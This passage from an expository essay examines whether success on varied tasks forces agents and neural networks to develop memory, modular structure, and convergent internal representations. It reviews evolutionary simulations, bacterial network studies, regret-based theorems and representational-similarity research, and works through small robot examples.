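An agent whose observations never distinguished the gates couldn't learn this from them, so a designer or a selection process would have to supply it. Natural selection can do so in principle, because a parasite in a water hole affects an animal's survival whether or not the animal can detect it.

If the goals refer only to observations, recovering the transition probabilities may be impossible. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on them at all. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities an observer could recover in less extreme cases. Nayebi avoids the question by using lottery bets to recover the chances of future observations instead of the hidden probabilities behind them.

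| Result | What the agent must do | How well it must do it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aliasing (Theorem 5) | Bet on future observations | Low average regret | Its internal state differs where confident bets are opposite |
| Lottery bets (Theorem 3) | Choose between tests and known odds | Low average regret | An observer can estimate the probability of each test |
| Separation theorem | Pursue goals in unknown domains | Near-optimal for every goal in every domain | Its memory differs between domains at the bottleneck |
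| Decoding theorem | Keep enough information to value every action for the extra goals | Small error in every reachable situation | A decoder from memory to transition probabilities exists |
| Recovery under partial observation | Choose between goals about true states | Failure rate below one half on every goal | An observer can estimate the hidden transition probabilities |

A task with hidden states doesn't always require memory, because an agent can sometimes use randomness instead. In an example from Cifuentes, two states look the same but need different actions, as if a robot had to turn left at one junction and right at the next. A robot without memory that always makes the same turn at junctions that look alike will never reach its goal, but one that tosses a coin at each junction will eventually get there with probability 1. Tossing a coin doesn't solve the problem in the no-aliasing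 argument, because each bet allows only one answer. It also isn't enough in general for the separation theorem, where later rewards count for less and every wrong turn lowers the robot's score.

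## Do varied tasks produce modular agents?

A delivery robot may have to remember whether a bridge is open and whether there is a festival today. It could store the two facts in separate parts or mix them together in one. A mechanism has structural modularity if its parts have many connections within them and few between them. Engineers like this arrangement because they can repair or replace one part without disturbing the rest.

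Living things are often modular too. *Evolution of Modularity*, a LessWrong post, notes that proteins have subunits that keep their function when biologists fuse them to other proteins, and that changing a few genes can make a fly grow legs where its antennae should be. But when people design circuits by simulated evolution, the circuits usually aren't modular. Selecting for success alone doesn't seem to produce modules, so biologists have looked for another condition that does.

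### Measuring modularity

The standard measure, Q, compares the share of connections that lie inside modules with the share expected by chance. For a network with E connections,

Q = Σ [ eᵢ/E − (dᵢ/2E)² ],

where eᵢ is the number of connections inside module i and dᵢ is the total number of connection ends at its nodes. Two triangles joined by a single link have seven connections. Each triangle has three connections inside it and seven connection ends, which contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.18, so Q is 0.36.

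The modules aren't known in advance, so a computer searches for the division with the highest Q. This search finds a division with a fairly high Q even in a random network. Many researchers therefore use a normalised version, Qm = (Q − Q_rand)/(Q_max − Q_rand), where Q_rand is the average for shuffled networks and Q_max is 1 − 1/M for a network with M modules. A Qm of zero means the network is no more modular than the average shuffled one.

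### Goals that change but share sub-goals

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that modules evolve when goals keep changing but the sub-goals stay the same. They simulated the evolution of logic circuits and small neural networks. In each generation, the computer made random changes to a population of networks and kept the ones that performed best.

One of their goals for circuits was "x differs from y, and z differs from w", where each letter is a yes-or-no input. After 20 generations they replaced "and" with "or", then kept switching between the two. The two goals require different answers for 8 of the 16 possible input combinations, so a circuit that is perfect for one goal is right only half the time on the other. If the circuit has one part that compares x with y, another that compares z with w, and a third that combines the results, only the third part has to change when the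 goal switches. In a circuit without such separate parts, a change that corrects one answer is likely to spoil others.

Evolution usually produced non-modular networks when the goal was fixed, but it produced networks with a module for each sub-goal when the goals varied in this way. If the goal then stopped changing, the modules quickly broke down, because non-modular networks could do slightly better at a single goal.

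In 2007, Kashtan, Elad Noor and Alon reported that changing goals could also speed up evolution. They counted the generations a random population needed to reach a given goal. Populations whose goals varied modularly often reached it much sooner than populations that had pursued only that goal, and the advantage was greater for harder problems.

This is surprising, since the first populations spent much of their time on something else. To explain it, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, analysed a model simple enough to solve exactly. A system with just two connections can illustrate how changing goals lead to a modular solution. Suppose its output is ax + by, and evolution adjusts a and b:

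1. In the first environment, x and y are both 1 and the correct output is 1. Every solution with a + b = 1 is perfect. From a = b = 0, the shortest way to a solution leads to a = b = ½, which mixes the two inputs.
2. In the second environment, x is 1, y is −1 and the correct output is still 1. Now a − b must equal 1. The shortest way from a = b = ½ leads to a = 1 and b = 0, which copies x and ignores y.
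3. This solution also works in the first environment, so it survives every later switch.

Both environments share the sub-goal of copying x, but only the change between them reveals it. The example also shows why modules can decay. If strong connections carry a small penalty, such as a² + b², and the first environment becomes permanent, the system drifts back to a = b = ½, which is equally accurate and has half the penalty.

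The effect depends on how the goals change. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes a simulation of hosts and parasites in which the target for the host's gene activity kept alternating. Modularity didn't increase for any combination of parameters, even when only half of the genes were involved in the contest with the parasites. A changing environment also doesn't always help a population find better solutions. *The variability of evolvability* (2025) compared changing and static environments in 105 set-ups and found that the effect on the highest fitness reached varied between set-ups.

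It is also unknown how many natural environments change modularly, or whether they change fast enough to have this effect, as Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) point out in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*.

Kashtan and Alon's experiment is also hard to use in a selection argument about general agents, because the circuits didn't receive their goal as an input. No circuit could succeed at both goals, so the circuits had to evolve again after each switch. The experiment therefore selected for circuits that were easy to change, whereas a general agent has to do well at all its tasks without any change to its design.

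### A cost on connections

Clune and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, which works even if the goal never changes. Connections are a burden on an animal, which has to grow and maintain its nerve fibres and supply energy for the signals they carry. Long fibres also delay those signals. The neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal suggested in the nineteenth century that pressure to save wiring might produce modules as a side effect.

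To test this, Clune and colleagues used a problem from the earlier work on changing goals. A network receives an image of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side count as objects, and the network must output whether there is an object on both sides. Its score is the percentage of the 256 possible images it classifies correctly.

The researchers evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations and repeated this 50 times under each of two conditions. In one condition, selection favoured only a high score, while in the other it also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of the connections. The program considered this cost in only 25% of comparisons, which made it secondary to the score.

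| Result | Score only | Score and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median score | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with nodes that perfectly solve each half of the problem | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt when "both sides" becomes "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt to the opposite change | 222.5 | 12 |

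(The last two rows come from additional runs that started with networks that were already perfect.)

The networks with a connection cost did better at the task, although they were selected for having fewer connections as well as for performance. Clune and colleagues suggest that this is because these networks had fewer connections to get right, and because a mutation in a modular network does less damage to the rest of the network.

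Several checks support the conclusion that the cost produced the modules. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results, so the modules didn't depend on geometry. The effect did not appear when a random number replaced the cost, or when mutations were ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one.

Clune and colleagues then searched for the best network at every combination of cost and modularity. They found networks that performed the task perfectly throughout the range, including many that were high-cost and not modular. Those networks are counterexamples to any selection theorem that derives structural modularity from success at this task alone. But all the lowest-cost perfect networks they found were highly modular, so inferring modularity requires a premise about cost as well as success.

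Modularity also increased on a problem that can't be split into halves, where the network had to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on. The increase was smaller, but it means a modular network isn't proof of a modular task. Even on the divisible problem, the left and right inputs didn't end up in separate modules in 44% of the runs with a connection cost.

The system with two connections shows how penalising connections can produce a sparse network that keeps the wrong one. In the first environment, x and y are always equal, so the penalty favours using one input instead of two. But it doesn't favour x over y, because copying either works equally well there, and a system that copies y will fail in the second environment.

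The two explanations are compatible. When Clune and colleagues combined a connection cost with changing goals, modularity was higher than with either alone. The cost alone produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their most effective, and more than slowly changing goals did. A connection cost can also produce modules made of smaller modules. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that networks evolved this hierarchy only with a connection cost, even when the task was hierarchical.

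Whether this explains modules in living things depends on the kind of network. There is good evidence that brains and blood vessels have evolved to save material. For networks of genes or chemical reactions, which have no wires, Clune and colleagues could only suggest why extra connections might be a disadvantage. For example, the DNA near a gene has room for only a limited number of molecules that regulate it.

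### Specialisation and side effects

*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) describes a third way for modules to evolve, which is closer to the situation of a general agent. The cells in an animal's eye and leg have the same genes but need different patterns of gene activity. When a new pattern evolves for the leg, the old one for the eye has to keep working.

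Suppose the two patterns agree on genes 1 to 5 and differ on genes 6 to 10. If the two groups regulate each other heavily, a mutation that gives genes 6 to 10 their new activity in the leg is likely to disturb genes 1 to 5. If the groups have few connections, genes 6 to 10 can change while genes 1 to 5 stay the same. In this example, a single set of genes has to produce every pattern, each under its own conditions, just as a robot with a single policy has to deliver to every address. Kashtan and Alon's scenario instead requires new mutations each time the goal changes.

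In all three accounts, modules help with something that selection favours, such as rapid adaptation or less wiring. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* contrasts accounts in which modularity has a direct advantage with those in which it is only a side effect of how evolution proceeds. Gene duplication can have this side effect. If a mutation copies a group of interacting genes, the copies may also interact mainly among themselves, so the network gains a new cluster whether or not clusters are useful.

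Kazuhiro Takemoto, a bioinformatician, built a model of this kind for metabolic networks, the chemical reactions that keep a cell alive. In his model, modules arise as the network grows, without any changes in goals or habitat. If he is right, biologists can't infer from a network's modules that success required them, or even that selection favoured them.

### Bacteria in stable and variable habitats

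If changing goals produce modules, species from variable habitats should have more modular networks. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, tested this on 117 species of bacteria. They sorted the species into six classes by habitat, from what they considered the most stable (only in or on a host) to the most variable (soil). In each metabolic network, the nodes were chemicals and the connections were reactions that turn one into another.

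The idea of modular sub-goals makes sense for bacteria. A cell has to make the amino acid histidine when its surroundings lack it, but can import it and shut down production when it is available. Over time, a bacterium in a variable habitat faces many combinations of such requirements.

Parter and colleagues found that modularity increased with habitat variability. Modules in species from variable habitats also tended to have a single biological function, while those in species from stable habitats usually mixed several functions.

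They also compared two related bacteria. *E. coli* moves between its host's gut and the outside world, and has separate pathways for making histidine and purines, which are components of DNA. Both pathways can produce the same intermediate chemical. *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids, so it always has to make histidine. Its purine pathway can therefore rely on the histidine pathway for that chemical, and the two have partly merged. This resembles what happened in the simulations when a goal stopped changing.

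The correlation across species was less well supported. Bacteria from variable habitats also tend to have larger networks, and adjusting for size greatly reduced the correlation. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (Takemoto, 2013) repeated the analysis for 115 of the species with an updated database of reactions, and the correlation almost disappeared.

| Analysis | Correlation between habitat variability and modularity |
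|---|---|
| Parter and colleagues, all networks | 0.63 |
| Parter and colleagues, networks reduced to 60 chemicals | 0.59 |
| Parter and colleagues, adjusted for network size | 0.24 |
| Takemoto, early database | 0.31 |
| Takemoto, updated database | −0.03 |

Takemoto's method differed slightly from that of Parter and colleagues, since he connected two chemicals only if carbon atoms passed from one to the other. That difference can't fully explain his different result, because his method still found a positive correlation in the early data. He concluded that the original result was probably due to missing reactions. The updated networks had, on average, 59% more chemicals and 69% more connections. In species from variable habitats, more of the new connections were between chemicals already in the network, which blurred the boundaries between modules. Species from the most stable habitats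 more often gained whole new pathways.

Other comparisons have also failed to find the link. *Current Understanding of the Formation and Adaptation of Metabolic Systems*, a review by Takemoto, reports no such link in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. Takemoto (2015), in *Habitat variability does not generally promote metabolic network modularity*, also found none in flies and mammals. In a larger set of 383 bacteria, Takemoto found that modularity varied slightly with growth conditions instead. Networks were less modular in species that need oxygen and in species that live at extremely high temperatures.

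These results remove the main field evidence for the hypothesis, but they don't refute it. Takemoto himself thinks the six classes may be a poor measure of how much a habitat varies. A soil bacterium might spend most of its life in one crumb of soil, and only three of the 117 species were in the soil class. Simulations also still support the hypothesis, including those of bacterial metabolism in *Stochastically varying environments promote evolution of modularity and hierarchy* (Goodman and Feldman, 2016). So changing environments can produce modules, but there is no good evidence that they explain the differences between real species.

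Even a reliable correlation between modularity and habitat variety wouldn't show that varied habitats produce modularity. Zhou and Nakhleh (2012), in *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks*, note that the causation could run the other way. If modular species adapt more easily, they may spread into more kinds of habitat, whatever made them modular.

### What low regret implies

None of these experiments proves that an agent must be modular to succeed. Nayebi proves a theorem about modularity (Corollary 3), but its conclusion is about information rather than structure.

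Suppose the tests an agent faces fall into separate blocks. For example, 80% of the robot's bets are about crossing the bridge and 20% are about getting through the market square. The corollary applies the no-aliasing argument to each block separately:

1. The agent's overall regret δ̄ is the average of its regrets on the blocks, weighted by the share pᵢ of tests in each. Since regret is never negative, the regret on block i can't be more than δ̄/pᵢ.
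2. Let Aᵢ be the share of draws within block i in which the agent merges two histories that call for opposite bets, with margins of at least γ. The regret on that block is then at least Aᵢ·c/2, where c depends only on γ.
3. Therefore Aᵢ is at most 2δ̄/(pᵢc).

With a margin of 0.3, c is 0.75. If the robot's overall regret is 0.015, it can merge such histories on at most 5% of draws about the bridge and 20% of draws about the square. If only 1% of the tests were about the square, the limit for the square would be 400%, which rules nothing out. An agent can therefore have low regret overall and still know nothing about a subject that rarely comes up.

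As regret approaches zero, the agent's memory must keep every distinction of this kind that any block requires, a property called informational modularity. The name is a little misleading, because the agent doesn't need a separate memory for each block. The limit for every block involves the same internal state, so one undivided memory that holds everything is enough. For example, a robot that records its whole day on a single tape has informational modularity.

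Even the smallest possible memory need not have separate parts. Suppose the robot has to remember two independent facts, whether the bridge is open and whether there is a festival, using two memory cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. Each cell could store one fact. Alternatively, the first cell could be 1 if the bridge is open, and the second could be 1 if the bridge is open or there is a festival, but not both. The robot can still recover both facts, since there is a festival whenever the cells differ. Both arrangements have four states and allow the same bets, so neither low regret nor a limit on memory can favour one over the other.

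The two arrangements differ in how far an error spreads. If the first cell flips, the robot is wrong only about the bridge in the obvious arrangement, but wrong about both the bridge and the festival in the mixed one. The mixed arrangement also needs six connections rather than four, if each cell needs a connection from every fact it depends on and each answer needs one from every cell it uses. A penalty on connections would therefore favour separate cells, as it did in Clune and colleagues' simulations, but the corollary doesn't include such a penalty among its premises.

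In his discussion, Nayebi predicts that "modular specialization" will appear across different designs as AI systems become more capable. That may be true, but Corollary 3 supports the prediction only if "modular" is used in the purely informational sense.

### Modules in trained neural networks

Artificial neural networks provide a more direct test, because researchers can train one network on many tasks and then examine every unit. In an early example from 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals, which involved memory, decisions, sorting things into categories and holding back a response. After training, the networks contained clusters of units that specialised in different mental processes. The units in each cluster were active in the same tasks, which is evidence of a division of labour but doesn't show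 that the clusters had few connections between them.

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity* (2025), Will Dorrell and colleagues explain why units sometimes specialise and sometimes don't. Their theory concerns networks whose activity, like that of biological neurons, can't be negative and uses energy. Whether such a network uses less energy when each neuron represents one variable or a mixture depends mainly on which combinations of the variables' values occur.

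Suppose, for example, that two variables, x and y, each range from −1 to 1 and average zero, and that each neuron's energy use is its average squared activity. Separate neurons can have activities x + 1 and y + 1, where the added 1 keeps each from going negative. Mixed neurons can carry the same information with activities (x + y)/√2 + k and (x − y)/√2 + k, where k is the smallest constant that keeps both from going negative. The variation in x and y adds the same amount to total energy use in both arrangements, so only the constants make a difference. They add 1 + 1 = 2 for the separate neurons and 2k² for the mixed ones.

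If every combination occurs, x and y are sometimes both −1. Then k must be √2, the mixed neurons' constants add a penalty of 4, and separate neurons have the lower total penalty. But suppose one variable is extreme only when the other is near its average, so that |x| + |y| is never more than 1. Then k only has to be 1/√2, the constants add a penalty of 1, and mixed neurons have the lower total. Any correlation between x and y cancels out of this comparison. Separate neurons can therefore have the lower penalty even when two variables are strongly correlated, as long as every extreme combination sometimes occurs.

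This makes the idea of varied tasks more precise. Even if the robot's bridge and festival vary a lot, a mixed representation may use less energy than separate neurons when certain combinations never arise. If all the combinations arise, even rarely, separate neurons use less. Like the wiring argument, this one depends on a penalty, in this case for using energy. A network whose units could take negative values without an added penalty would not have this reason to separate the variables.

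The reverse inference, from separate structure to separate functions, is also unreliable. Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman tested it in a 2025 study of small artificial networks, where they could control how sharply the connections were divided into modules. Dividing a network this way did not generally guarantee that each module specialised in its own part of the task. Modules specialised only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and were more likely to do so when the network's resources were tightly limited. Specialisation also changed as information passed between the modules, so a module that handled only its own part of the task at one moment could be handling both parts a little later.

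## Do agents that master the same tasks represent the world alike?

The results on memory and modularity concern one agent at a time, but Nayebi also compares two agents that are both good at the same bets. His Corollary 5 gives conditions under which an observer who knows one agent's internal state can work out the other's. This is the weakest kind of representational match, because it only requires that someone could translate each agent's states into the other's. Stronger kinds also require similar geometry, so that situations close together in one agent's memory are close together in the other's.

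### The same bets, different memories

Suppose several robots bet on whether they can cross the bridge and whether they can get through the market square in under 15 minutes. The chance of success at each is either 80% or 20%, depending on the morning's events. The robots bet at a junction that always looks the same, so they can only answer from memory.

| What the robot learned in the morning | Bridge bet | Square bet | Robot A stores | Robot B stores | Robot C stores |
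|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio: bridge in service; no festival stalls | yes | yes | 00 | 1 | a |
| Cyclist: bridge in service; no festival stalls | yes | yes | 00 | 1 | b |
| Radio: bridge in service; festival stalls | yes | no | 01 | 4 | c |
| Radio: engineers on bridge; no festival stalls | no | yes | 10 | 3 | d |
| Radio: engineers on bridge; festival stalls | no | no | 11 | 2 | e |

The proof has three steps:

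1. By the no-aliasing argument, a robot whose regret approaches zero can't have the same internal state after two histories that call for opposite confident bets. The last four rows therefore need four different states.
2. Nayebi assumes minimality, which means that the internal state draws no distinctions beyond those the tasks require. The first two rows call for the same bets, so they must share a state.
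3. Each robot that meets both conditions has exactly one state for each combination of bets. To translate A's state into B's, an observer finds the bets that go with A's state and then the state B has for those bets. For example, 01 becomes 4.

Low regret guarantees only that each robot's memory determines the required bets. The proof needs minimality to show that the bets also determine the memory, and a robot can succeed without being minimal. Robot C bets as well as the others but also remembers who told it about the bridge. An observer can translate C's states into A's but not A's into C's, because A's state 00 could be either a or b in C. If a fourth robot forgot who brought the news but remembered whether it had rained, nobody could translate between its memory and C's in either direction.

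Nayebi needs one more assumption. A history may leave some bets without a clear answer, and he records these as a third possibility beside yes and no. He then assumes that whenever two histories have different records, some test requires opposite confident bets. This rules out cases like a vague radio report that leaves a 50% chance that the bridge is open. Both answers are then equally good, so one robot can store the report with the good reports and another with the bad ones. Both robots have zero regret and only two states, but neither robot's state determines the other's, so without this assumption even two agents that waste no memory need not match.

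The match in Corollary 5 also doesn't imply that the agents' states have the same geometry. The translation between A and B is perfect, but if we read the stored numbers as positions, A's states are the corners of a square and B's are points on a line. An open bridge without a festival (00) and a closed bridge with one (11) are at opposite corners in A but next to each other in B, at 1 and 2. An observer can tell whether the bridge is open from A's first cell, but no single cut-off on B's line separates the open days (1 and 4) from the closed ones (2 and 3).

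### Fewer solutions to harder tasks

In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a more general idea, the contravariance principle. They argue that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can solve it, and the more alike those systems are likely to be. They count one task as harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. For example, many kinds of network can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories.

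The robots' memories illustrate the principle. There are 52 ways to group the five histories in the table into internal states. Only ten of them let a robot bet well on the bridge, and only two let it bet well on both the bridge and the square. Minimality then rules out the one that separates the radio from the cyclist.

The first half of the principle is true by definition, as Cao and Yamins acknowledge, because adding a requirement can't increase the number of solutions. The second half is an empirical claim, because a small set of solutions can still contain very different ones. For example, robots A and B group the histories identically but have different geometries.

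Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of the principle for layered neural networks in *Contravariance Theory*. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The proofs use two kinds of alignment. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map, plus a constant, turns one network's activity there into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their units match one to one, apart from a change of scale.

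Their first theorem shows that weak alignment at two successive layers implies strong alignment, in that the units the task uses must match individually. Suppose one network has units that receive x and y, and the other has units that receive x + y and x − y. The two are weakly aligned at this point, because each pair of numbers is a linear function of the other. Each unit then sets negative values to zero, so the first network's outputs have kinks where x or y crosses zero, and the second network's have kinks where x = −y and x = y. A linear map can't move a kink, so if the next layer uses these outputs, the two networks can't be weakly aligned there as well.

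Task difficulty here means the smallest number of units that a network of this design needs at that layer to solve the task. If the layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 60, at least 60% of the first network's units have a match in the second.

The second theorem assumes only weak alignment at the last layer. If both networks are minimal, meaning that no layer contains redundant units, alignment spreads backwards one layer at a time. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering, after a pattern in image-recognition networks that start from different random settings. These networks' activity is nearly linearly equivalent before each nonlinear step, less so after it, and nearly equivalent again once the next layer forms its weighted sums.

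These theorems are stronger than Corollary 5, since they limit how complicated the translation can be. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similar solutions in brains and artificial networks are probably inevitable. That conclusion depends on three premises that nobody has established:

- The networks must be minimal. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that saving energy could make brains minimal, but they describe this as speculation.
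- The last layers must already match. Two networks can choose the right label for every photograph and still give the wrong labels very different scores, so equal success doesn't guarantee this.
- Zippering can fail for exceptional parameter settings. These have probability zero if all settings are equally likely, but training doesn't choose settings that way. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason for training to favour the exceptions.

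For networks whose last layers match only approximately, the guarantee weakens with depth. If the error can triple with each step back from the last layer, five steps can multiply the squared error by 59,049. Yamins and Nayebi haven't yet calculated these factors for real networks.

A more direct test gave encouraging results, but they depend on what is compared. Yamins and Nayebi report that in 2025 Ann Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks made the activity patterns of separately trained recurrent networks more similar but their connection weights more different. Harder tasks seem to constrain what a network computes more than how its connections compute it.

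### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The contravariance principle concerns systems that solve the same task. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different tasks, and even different kinds of data, are also becoming alike. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Photographs and sentences are like different shadows of the same events, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either are converging on a shared statistical model of those events.

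Their main argument about tasks, the multitask scaling hypothesis, repeats the counting argument that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for some of those tasks. They add that larger networks are better at finding the best solution, if there is one. They also expect a bias towards simple solutions to stop large networks from adding needless complications. This bias would serve the same purpose as minimality in Corollary 5.

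"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" shows what the networks would converge on in one idealised case. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of things that occurred close together from random pairs. The best such network gives each pair a similarity that depends on how often the two things occur together, divided by how often they would by chance. The similarity is the logarithm of that ratio, plus a constant. If snow appears in 10% of scenes, skis in 4% and both in 2%, they occur together five times as often as the 0.4% expected by chance, so their similarity is ln 5, or about 1.6, plus the constant. A network that sees photographs and one that reads captions learn the same similarity, provided each photograph and each caption fully determines the event.

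Real captions leave things out, sometimes because they seem too obvious to mention. If writers mention snow in half of all snowy scenes but in only a quarter of those with skis, the two words occur together only 2.5 times as often as they would by chance, and the similarity falls to 0.9. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions made language networks agree more with vision networks. They also accept that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that two networks can't converge if they receive fundamentally different information.

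To measure agreement, they used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others with the most similar representations in a vision network, and did the same for its caption in a language network. The score is the average fraction of the ten that the two lists share. It depends on which representations are close together, so it can be low even when a perfect translation exists between the two networks' representations. With two neighbours instead of ten, robots A and B would score 0.5, the lowest possible score for four states.

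Language networks that predicted text better agreed more with vision networks, but the agreement score reached only 0.16, meaning that the networks shared about 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01. The result is strong evidence that the networks share some structure, but poor evidence that they share a single representation. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

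They also compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that did well on more of 19 image-classification tasks had representations more similar to one another. However, the networks differed in design and training data. Sixty came from two standard families trained by the same general method, many on artificial images, and 17 were vision transformers, a newer design. The transformers probably solved the most tasks, in which case their similarity could come partly from their shared design.

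The result also depended on the measure. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items instead of just nearest neighbours, showed only a very weak trend. Huh and colleagues defend the nearest-neighbour measure by arguing that the exact similarity between two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This is reasonable if the aim is to find shared structure, but it means that "converging" describes only part of the representations' geometry.

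### What later tests found

Later work has focused on which part of their representations networks come to share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an "Aristotelian" alternative, in which networks converge on local neighbourhoods rather than a complete geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that convergence is limited to neighbourhoods. In its comparisons of vision and language networks, agreement on both local and large-scale relations between items persisted after calibration and generally grew with network size. Agreement was much weaker when the test required distances to match more exactly.

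Similarity scores need calibration because some agreement can arise without any shared understanding. For instance, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of another and kept the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score can rise by chance alone.

Comparisons between networks trained on the same kind of data are more favourable. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study of several dozen language models by Christopher Wolfram and Aaron Schein, in which layers at the same relative depth tended to have similar geometries. They also cite work on vision networks in which individual units matched clearly better than chance. Vision transformers were an exception in a 2025 study by Kapoor and colleagues. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the study measured the stream of activity between layers, where their theory predicts no unit-by-unit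 match, and should have measured units inside the layers. This reply is testable, but until someone tests it, it shows only that the theory can accommodate the result.

All these tests use networks that process images or text, not agents that choose actions. Two agents could agree that a gate looks like a door but disagree about what happens when they push it. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) takes up this question and describes the extension to transitions that depend on actions as largely unexplored.

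### When many tasks reveal the same variables

We have a more specific reason to expect similar geometry when an agent's tasks all depend on the same few underlying variables. In 2023, Jeffrey Johnston and Stefano Fusi trained networks to answer several yes-or-no questions about such variables. Learning multiple tasks led the networks to represent the variables in what neuroscientists call an abstract form, under both supervised and reinforcement learning.

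Abstract here means that a rule for reading one variable keeps working when the others change. Robot A's memory is abstract because its first cell shows the state of the bridge whether or not there is a festival. Robot B's memory is not abstract, because it stores the state of the bridge differently on festival days. On ordinary days it stores 1 for an open bridge and 3 for a closed one, so a cut-off at 2.5 separates them. On festival days it stores 4 for an open bridge and 2 for a closed one, so the same rule gets both wrong.

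*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), by Pantelis Vafidis and colleagues, connects the result to a proof. The idea resembles finding a place on a map from its distances to known lines. Suppose a robot estimates its position with a standard error of one street in every direction. It has to give the probabilities that it is east of the railway and that it is north of the canal.

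1. If the estimate is one street east of the railway, the right answer to the first question is 84%. If it is two streets east, the right answer is 98%. Each answer therefore reveals the distance from the railway.
2. The answer about the canal reveals the distance from the canal in the same way. As long as the railway and the canal aren't parallel, the two distances fix the estimated position.
3. The network produces each answer by taking a weighted sum of the activity in its last layer and squashing the result into a probability. An observer who undoes the squashing gets a weighted sum that equals the distance (exactly if the squashing function has the right shape, and approximately otherwise). The position is therefore readable from the last layer by weighted sums alone.

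The conclusion depends on the number and kind of tasks. With D underlying variables, the network needs at least D questions, and their boundaries must point in independent directions. A hundred questions about lines parallel to the railway would reveal only one coordinate. The questions must also involve uncertainty. A robot that always knew its exact position would answer 0% or 100%, which shows only which side of the line it is on. (Nayebi's bets at even odds had the same limitation.)

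Step 3 also depends on how the network produces its answers. Robot B answers both of its questions perfectly, but it needs something more complicated than a weighted sum to read the bridge from its memory. A network with several more layers between its memory and its answers could do this, so success alone would not require the memory itself to be abstract. The argument does not single out east and north as the network's own axes either, because weighted sums can read north-east and north-west just as easily.

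Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks and transformers on tasks of this kind and found that both learned such representations. This is good evidence for the mechanism when experimenters choose a few variables and ask many questions about them. The result is harder to apply to a general agent, because nobody has a list of the variables its tasks share.

Resource limits could strengthen or weaken the effect. Huh and colleagues suggest that an agent with a narrow purpose may do better with a shortcut that doesn't reflect reality, and that such shortcuts will matter more if energy and computing power become scarce. Vafidis and colleagues argue that energy limits may instead encourage simple features that are useful for many tasks. Both seem possible in the robots' table. With limited memory, a robot with only bridge bets would forget the festival, but a robot with both kinds of bet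 would have to remember it and could save memory only by forgetting things like the cyclist.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, describes a case in which success put almost no constraint on a network's internal organisation. Each network in the study draws a single picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning that pixel's colour. Every internal unit also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could display each unit's activity as a picture.

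Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and the program bred new ones from them. The researchers used gradient descent, the standard training method, to train networks of the same design to draw the same pictures. The trained networks had very different internal structure from the evolved ones. In the evolved network that drew a skull, units corresponded to meaningful parts of the image, and changing a single connection could open or close the mouth. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the skull in ways that didn't correspond to its parts.

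Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes related things separately, for example by drawing the two sides of a symmetrical face independently. It is entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesise that large AI models have the same problem, and that it may limit how well these models generalise and learn.

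The case is a counterexample to the claim that equal performance implies equal representation, but it doesn't refute the convergence theorems. Drawing one picture is a narrow task, so the contravariance principle predicts many different solutions. A fractured network is also redundant, which violates the assumption of minimality. It would be a bigger problem for the theorems if ordinary training usually produced redundant networks. This experiment gives some reason to take that possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how common such networks are when tasks are harder and more varied.

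The difference also shows that two networks can match on familiar inputs and still differ internally. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be equivalent on all observed data but predict different effects from an intervention. The outputs of the two skull networks look the same until someone changes a connection.

### Networks and brains

Comparing networks with brains is a harder test of convergence, because evolution and gradient descent work on such different materials. Researchers usually show the same images to an animal and an artificial network. Using some of the images, they fit each brain recording as a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units, then test how well that sum predicts the brain's responses to the other images.

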